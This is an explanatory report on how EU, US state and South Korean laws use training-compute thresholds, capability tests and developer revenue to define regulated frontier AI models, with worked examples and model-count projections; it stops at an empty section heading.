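# How laws and AI companies decide which AI models belong to a regulated capability class

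## What is a regulated category of AI models, and what can define it?

Some laws, and some AI companies' safety policies, put extra duties on certain AI models. These models form a regulated category, and every category needs a rule for deciding which models belong to it. The rule may be based on how much computation went into a model, how well it does on tests, how much it helps people do harm, or which earlier model it came from. A model can belong to the category under one rule but not under another.

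Suppose a company trains a language model, Heron, with 3.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", so it classifies Heron as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (systemic-risk model, for short). The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with inspections, restrictions on access and fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Several American state laws set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. Heron's training used about a third of that, so the company has no additional duties under those laws because of Heron.

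### How a model is made, and how to count the work

A language model is a network of many simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the network predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first and largest stage is pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers, and usually costs far less.

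Anyone who has the file containing a trained model's weights can run the model or fine-tune it into a different one, so it matters that some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models). In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities this way even if the developer has no access to the teacher's weights.

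Laws and company policies repeatedly use two measures of the result, benchmarks and uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score models. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. If 20 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 35 in 100 could with the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

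Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, measures the work and not the result. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for large models of the commonest design, the dense transformer, in which every weight takes part in processing every token:

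C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters (nearly all of them weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Heron has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

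A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. With 16,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, Heron's training would last about 65 days. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move Heron across either line, but it could mean that a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 was actually above 10^25.

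Neither calculation determines which computation to include. Under the guidelines, if a developer has a model generate 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, the total includes the computation used to generate all 100. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge. Training compute therefore depends partly on accounting rules, though it is still a much firmer measure than most of the alternatives.

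### The elements of a definition

In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI sorts the possible elements of a definition into five groups: technical inputs, capabilities, risk, how well regulators understand the model, and the context in which people use it. A definition can also use the model's lineage, meaning the chain of models from which it was made, and the size of its developer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise legislators to consider when each of these elements first becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it.

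| Element | What it measures | When it can be known | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs | Training compute, parameters, amount and type of data | Before training, as an estimate | The developer; for compute, also whoever runs or monitors the data centre |
| Capabilities | What the model can do on tests | After training | Anyone with enough access to repeat the tests |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | After training, and then only roughly | Experts, who lack an agreed method |
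| How well the model is understood | Whether its abilities and dangers are familiar | Whenever a regulator compares it with known models | The regulator |
| Deployment context | Number and kind of users, and what they do | After release | The company hosting the model; for open weights, perhaps nobody |
| Lineage | Which weights or outputs went into the model | When its developer chooses the starting point | The developer; outsiders need records or technical tests |
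| Size of the developer | Revenue, staff or spending | Before training | Auditors and public authorities |

Legislators have mostly used training compute to define regulated categories. Much of its appeal is that a developer budgets for compute before training starts and can therefore prepare for the duties that will follow. A rule about handling training data, for example, would make little sense if the developer learned only after release that it applied.

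Compute is easy to verify for the developer, who has the logs, but less so for a regulator. The Institute for Law & AI counts easy verification among the advantages of compute, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it compared all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to decide whether it covered them, which led to "widespread null compliance".

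A definition based on capabilities is closer to what legislators care about, and it does not become outdated when someone finds a cheaper way to train. However, it can hardly govern training itself, because the test results come afterwards. It also needs a standard of comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance on general benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the two definitions as similar, but they would give different results if progress stalled. Few new models would then beat the year-old ones, so the Forum's category would have almost no members, while the other would grow as slower developers caught up with the leaders. Both definitions also miss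 a specialised model that scores poorly on general tests but is dangerous in one field.

A law could define the category directly by risk. American aviation rules do something similar by requiring that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider such limits the ideal in principle, because a regulator could then leave a capable but harmless model alone. But they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to support a strict rule. AI regulators lack the long record of failures that aviation regulators can count.

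A definition based on how well regulators understand a model has a precedent in chemicals law. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats any substance missing from an official list as new, and makers need permission to produce it. A similar AI category would shrink as regulators came to understand the models in it. This idea has already had some indirect influence on the American figure of 10^26 operations, which goes back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, later rescinded by President Trump. The most capable models of the period had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so a model above 10^26 would have been unfamiliar. It is difficult to decide when a model has become familiar, and a regulator would need either a formal procedure or another measurable proxy to do so.

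How a model is deployed matters because some harms grow with the number of users. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach, for instance whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach can supplement a definition but probably isn't enough on its own, since the number of users is weak evidence of what a model can do.

Lineage helps classify models built from other models, which the other elements handle badly. Suppose a second company downloads Heron's weights and fine-tunes them with 10^22 operations. That is little compute by itself, but the new model starts with everything Heron learned. A rule can count the parent's compute, treat the descendant as a new model only after a large enough change, or ignore parentage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes the second approach to responsibility. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's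 obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Developer size is the easiest element to check and perhaps the least informative. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of size such as headcount. DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company, built highly influential models, and OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves small by some conventional measures when the California report appeared in June 2025. A size threshold would also cover a large bank or carmaker that is only trying out AI. Size makes more sense as a basis for exemptions meant to spare start-ups the paperwork.

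### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive if it catches models that do not need the extra duties, and under-inclusive if it misses models that do. A definition based on training compute can make both errors because it relies on two imperfect proxies. Compute is a proxy for capability, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and capability is a proxy for the risk the law addresses, because more capable models can do more harm.

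The link between compute and capability weakens when developers find better training methods or when gains come from outside pre-training. A rival model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and a better method might match Heron and stay outside the EU presumption. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvement comes increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, when a model works through a problem at length before answering. None of the regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches obligations to computation at the time of use.

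The risk a model poses depends on its capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the defences they would meet. Koessler and colleagues list the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, and how well prepared society is. Heron has the same capabilities whether it is offered through a monitored web service or as a free download, but I would expect insurers to charge different prices to cover the two.

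The AI Act writes this chain into law. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, and those capabilities put it in a category named after systemic risk. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs in that category once it has the capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the capabilities cannot be enough, because the Act defines systemic risk separately and a model must also meet that definition. On this reading, a developer could concede that its model passes the compute threshold and has the capabilities, and still contest the classification.

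Two drafts of a Californian bill, SB 1047, show how a small change in wording can shift the risk from over-inclusion to under-inclusion. The May 2024 draft covered models that either were trained with more than 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test guarded against under-inclusion and might have covered an efficiently trained Heron. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test and required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The cost requirement guarded against over-inclusion, since models above the compute threshold would fall out of the category as computing became cheaper. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

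A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, even if the law's text doesn't change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives figures showing that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, they would reach a threshold set at ten times their current compute in about 20 months. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. American export controls had the same problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold, the Clinton administration kept raising it, and eventually the metric itself became useless.

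### Lines that select and lines that trigger

How much these errors matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the line. A selecting line only picks out models for closer examination, while a triggering line requires stronger safeguards or bars release until they are in place. Wrongly selecting a harmless model creates some extra testing and paperwork for its developer, so a regulator can set a selecting line low. Wrongly triggering safeguards can keep a useful product off the market. But if a selecting line misses a dangerous model, the model may never get the tests that would have triggered stronger safeguards.

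Koessler and colleagues propose using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk estimates to help decide where to set the capability trigger. Using compute as a first filter has unusually broad support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which represents the industry's view, calls compute an initial filter at best, and Bommasani and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from a public policy perspective.

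Company policies set the clearest thresholds. OpenAI's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses along with others, has a "High" threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for capabilities that could open an unprecedented route. Both are capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, regardless of how many operations were needed to produce that ability.

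The EU's 10^25 line is mostly a selecting line. It does not stop Heron's release. If testing showed that Heron gave novices serious help in making a pathogen, the Commission could request safeguards or a recall based on the test results, not on the 3.6 × 10^25 operations. But crossing the line also requires Heron's developer to protect the model against theft and cyberattack, whatever the evaluations find.

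## Where do the laws in force draw the line?

The EU's AI Act defines its category by what a model can do, but it uses a training compute threshold to determine when developers must notify the European Commission. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. The American state laws are simpler. They define a frontier model by compute alone and sort developers by revenue.

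### The EU definition

Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It allows exceptions in both directions. Under its guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and neither is one that only plays chess. A specialised weather model could therefore be trained with far more than 10^25 operations without entering the systemic-risk category.

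Providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk line (roughly, the companies that put them on the EU market under their own names) still have some duties. They must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission excuses providers of genuinely open-source models from the first two duties, but only below the systemic-risk line. Heron's 3.6 × 10^25 operations put it above that line, so even if its developer released it under a free licence, the developer would have to meet all four duties as well as the safety ones.

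In law, a model crosses the line if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". According to the Commission's guidelines, this level will rise as models improve, so a model that matched the best in 2023 might fall well short of today's best. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model has to match them in every field or only in one dangerous field. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", which the guidelines leave the Commission to specify later.

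The 10^25 presumption serves as a substitute for now. Under Article 51, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, the Commission can also place a model in the category by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Read literally, the capability test also covers some models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The rival model from the previous section matches Heron after only 8 × 10^24 operations, so if Heron is among the most advanced models, the rival also has high-impact capabilities and the Act classifies it accordingly. But the European Commission tells providers below 10^25 that it does not expect them to notify it or comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model. For most developers, the compute threshold therefore decides in practice whether the duties apply. Capability matters only when a developer above the threshold contests its model's classification,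 or when the Commission wants to designate a model below it.

This reading is convenient for developers, but it might not hold. The European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Notification

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters more in practice, since the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins. Heron's developer could estimate Heron's compute as soon as it had chosen the numbers of parameters and tokens, so its two weeks would start before training began.

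Under the guidelines, the developer gives its estimated compute to two significant figures in the notification and explains how it arrived at the estimate. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting, because the total is cumulative. For example, if a company uses 9.5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and another 8 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning after release, the total reaches 1.03 × 10^25 and the company has two weeks to notify.

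The European Commission treats every version that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, whatever the releases are called, so the count of training operations continues from one release to the next. This also affects when the duties begin. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission accepts that this transitional period may still cover a version released now. A product launched this month could be above 10^25 operations without its provider yet owing the extra duties, because it comes from the same run as a model that was on the market before the cutoff. Outsiders may be unable to tell, since the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

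### Rebutting the presumption

Along with its notification, a provider may submit arguments that its model should "exceptionally" stay out of the category. The burden of proof is on the provider.

The more obvious argument is that the model, despite its compute, is not among the most advanced, perhaps because the training run went badly or the developer used an inefficient method. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results and strongly advises adding other details relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, size, training data, expected use of tools and context length (how much text it can take in at once). If the model does not exist yet, the provider can submit forecasts, for example ones extrapolated from the scores of smaller models trained in the same way. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers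 how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The argument would be harder to make for Heron, at 3.6 times the threshold, than for a model at 1.1 times.

A provider can also accept that its model has the capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission allows for this when it says that a model may lack systemic risks "for other reasons", which gives some support to the academic argument that capability alone cannot settle the classification. But under the Commission's guidelines, the provider cannot rely on safeguards, whether planned or already in place, though that is the argument companies would most naturally make. If Heron refuses to answer questions about pathogens, the Commission regards the refusals as a way of managing a systemic risk that Heron still has. The provider would need to show that Heron poses no systemic risk even without the refusals.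 A general-purpose model that matches the best in the world would probably fail that test.

The provider has to comply while the Commission considers its arguments against classification. If the Commission rejects them, the duties count from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A company that expects to release a better version in six months, which would make its evidence outdated, may well decide not to contest the classification.

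### Designation from below the line

For models below 10^25, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, gives it seven criteria to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, duration or energy use;
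- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as a specific example;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to;
- the model's reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The first three criteria are mostly about what went into the model, the last two are about how many people use it, and only the fifth directly covers what the model can do. The Annex gives no weights and no minimum score, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which carries the Act's explanation of the power, calls for an "overall assessment". Reaching 10,000 registered business users creates a presumption of high market impact, but this satisfies only one of the seven criteria and does not classify the model.

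The rival model would be a plausible candidate for designation. Its parameter count and compute would matter little, but its benchmark results would equal those of a model already in the category. The case for leaving it out would be even weaker if developers mostly used it to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, because the European Commission says that autonomy and tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

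A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model that was above the threshold but whose provider failed to notify it. Under the guidelines, the duties then apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may also be fined. A provider designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Arguing only that the original decision was wrong does not seem to qualify.

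According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. A simple majority can issue a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. An alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and decide whether to designate it. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the Commission's AI Office may refuse. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement started in August.

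There seems to be no public record of a successful rebuttal, or of a designation below the threshold. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because companies send notifications and rebuttals to the Commission privately, and a company could have rebutted its classification without anyone else knowing. The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, but no such list appears to be public. The ordinary route into the category does seem to be working. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them, and says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice that explains how to meet the duties.

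Designation looks like a low priority for now. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported on an internal document that moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the year's agenda. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a review of the compute threshold was among the items that stayed near the top, and it was unclear whether the Commission had dropped the lower-priority items for the year or only delayed them. The Commission can already designate a model under Annex XIII, but without new criteria, a developer at 8 × 10^24 operations has little basis for predicting what the Commission would do.

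### How a temporary American figure became permanent

The American threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to be temporary. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful models, define which models those were, and update the definition regularly. Until the department produced a definition, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Such a model might be dangerous at a thousandth of the compute, and a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed it.

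President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California's SB 1047 had already included the general figure. After the governor vetoed that bill, the legislature used the figure again in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, with the same phrase about integer or floating-point operations. It left out the lower figure for biological models. Officials were supposed to replace the general figure and then keep revising it, but it is now part of a statute, and changing it takes another statute.

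### The three state laws

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

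Every frontier developer has some duties under SB 53. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a listed route such as a model's help with a biological weapon. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation,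 apply only to large frontier developers.

The company must also explain in its framework what thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. California thus uses compute to select which models to regulate and lets each company decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. The EU defers less to companies, since the Commission can demand that a company reduce risks whatever its own thresholds are.

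A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it needs no safety framework. If a company with $600 million in revenue bought the start-up, the stricter duties would apply from the following year, even though the model would be the same. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would still have only the lighter duties.

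New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same scheme as California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 classified developers by how much they had spent on training compute and had a separate clause for distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 dropped that clause and adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers can already register. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

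Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and uses the same two numbers. The main difference is that large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this when the governor signed the law in July, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Because the three states share a definition, a company has to classify its model only once, but an error in the definition would affect all three. For example, none of these laws would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it were as capable as the best models, and none includes a power like the Commission's to designate such a model.

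### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also imposes safety duties on AI systems above a threshold of cumulative training compute. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above this threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to accidents.

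Under the Korean decree, these duties apply to a system above the compute threshold only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a serious and widespread risk to life, safety or basic rights. The Korean category is therefore narrower than the American one at the same threshold, because an American developer above 10^26 is covered on compute alone.

| Regime | Measure | Number | Can the developer rebut it? | Who may change the number? |
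|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed from training compute | 10^25 operations | Yes, but the duties apply in the meantime | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Training compute; revenue for the stricter duties | 10^26 operations; $500 million | No | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute; revenue for the stricter duties | 10^26 operations; $500 million | No | The legislature |
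| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Training compute; revenue for the stricter duties | 10^26 operations; $500 million | No | The legislature |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training compute, with further conditions on technology and risk | 10^26 operations | No presumption to rebut, but the further conditions must also hold | The government, by presidential decree |

Congress could replace the definitions in the American rows with a federal one. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the House and the Great American AI Act is a draft, so neither changes what developers have to do today.

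## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

Training compute still separates the largest general-purpose models from the thousands of smaller ones, which is the main purpose of a first filter. But it is a poor guide to which leading model is most capable, and it misses some small models that match the leading models of a few months earlier. The fixed thresholds in the statutes also cover more models every year.

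### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard case for using training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can quantify it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They wanted compute used only to select models for evaluation, not to determine which safeguards a model needs.

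Training compute correlates most strongly with capability when the training method stays the same. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they differed greatly in compute but probably little in method. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. It then uses that trend to predict the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from those of GPT-4, estimating that GPT-4.5 used ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

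Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list kept by a research group that tracks AI trends, includes a test of how well benchmark scores predict training compute. Epoch AI took models with known compute and predicted each one's compute from its scores, using data from the other models. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a model trained with 10^23 operations from one trained with 10^25, but not to classify models close to a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with more than four times its actual compute. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it suspected that scores and compute were related differently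 for them.

Training compute is harder to verify from outside than Heim and Koessler's argument might suggest. Epoch AI's list gives rough estimates of 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as the blog post assumes, its total would be about 2.1 × 10^26. The American threshold lies between these two figures for GPT-4.5. A regulator with access to records from OpenAI or its data centres could settle the question, but the public can't.

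### Cheaper routes to the same capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of language models, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If compute needs halve every eight months, a developer could match the performance of Heron, which used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, with fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it may not hold for skills such as programming, and it predates reasoning models.

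More recent evidence is mostly about price. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any other transformative technology. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower margins, so we can't tell from this how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance is falling.

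Small models have been catching up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, it usually takes less than a year for frontier capabilities to reach open models that can run on a personal computer. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 5.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the EU threshold. Some small models also learn from the outputs of larger ones, so their own training compute understates the total compute behind their capabilities.

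Pre-training for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took only about 3 × 10^24 operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below California's threshold. Yet tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that these models were far easier to hijack or persuade to break their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training compute is a poor indicator of this kind of weakness, which depends on how carefully a developer trains and protects its model.

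### Compute spent on answering

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On many tasks, reasoning models do better the longer they work on a problem. The laws count the operations used to train a model but not those it uses to answer, so a user can get more capability by paying for longer reasoning without changing the model's legal classification.

It is hard to say how much of today's performance comes from the compute a model uses when answering. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) judged, without measuring it, that this compute and reasoning techniques were likely to contribute as much to frontier capabilities as training compute. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons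 for longer. It gives no data for this, and the ratio surely varies by task. Repeated attempts help most when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming.

Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably all took less than 10^25 training operations. If so, o3-mini would have fallen below even the EU threshold, although it matched a recent flagship model in coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

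The laws handle the growth of post-training better, because both the EU and California count it towards a model's total training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that pre-training once used about 99% of that compute, and that by mid-2025 observers put post-training's share at 10% to 20%. An outsider who estimates compute only from parameters and pre-training tokens may therefore place a model below a threshold it has crossed.

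### A flagship with less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke the pattern that made compute attractive to legislators. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend, but it used less than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

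Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, where extra compute was bringing larger gains. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once the company had worked out how to scale up post-training. GPT-5 shows that a rule based on compute can rank a company's new flagship below the model it replaces, although one exception does not disprove the correlation between compute and capability.

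OpenAI's total effort had probably not shrunk. Its spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. In 2024, experiments used more of OpenAI's compute than final training runs and answering users combined. The European guidelines exclude failed experiments that contributed only knowledge, so a model's official total omits much of the work that improved it.

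### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Only two had estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate was speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

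Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes projections for later years by extending past trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released. In its median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. In its conservative scenario, investment stops growing once the data centres already under construction are finished. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a similar forecast for the EU threshold.

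| Threshold | Date | Number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33 identified, 22 more possible | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 1 or 2 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

The start of 2027 is weeks away, but there seems to be no public count to compare with the projected 30. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* still relied on the projections from May 2025. GPT-5 is a reason to suspect that 30 is too high, because the projection assumes that developers keep spending more on each of their largest runs.

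These are counts of training runs, and only of notable ones. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. It also leaves out models that are neither highly cited nor near the state of the art. The further a threshold falls behind the frontier, the more of these models exceed it. At 10^23 operations, for example, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above the threshold but considered only 156 of them notable.

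The chairs of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have said they drafted it for 5 to 15 providers. The 33 models came from only 12 developers, so the number of providers in mid-2025 was within that range, though near the top. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the models. Several of the 12 developers, such as the Saudi oil company Aramco, are not companies people usually associate with frontier AI. A few hundred models above the threshold would almost certainly mean more than 15 providers, and many of the newcomers would be smaller companies without a safety department.

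If the trends described in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* continue, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. Taking Grok 3 as the largest 2025 model, that would be about 5 × 10^29 operations, several thousand times the American threshold.

### The supercomputer precedent

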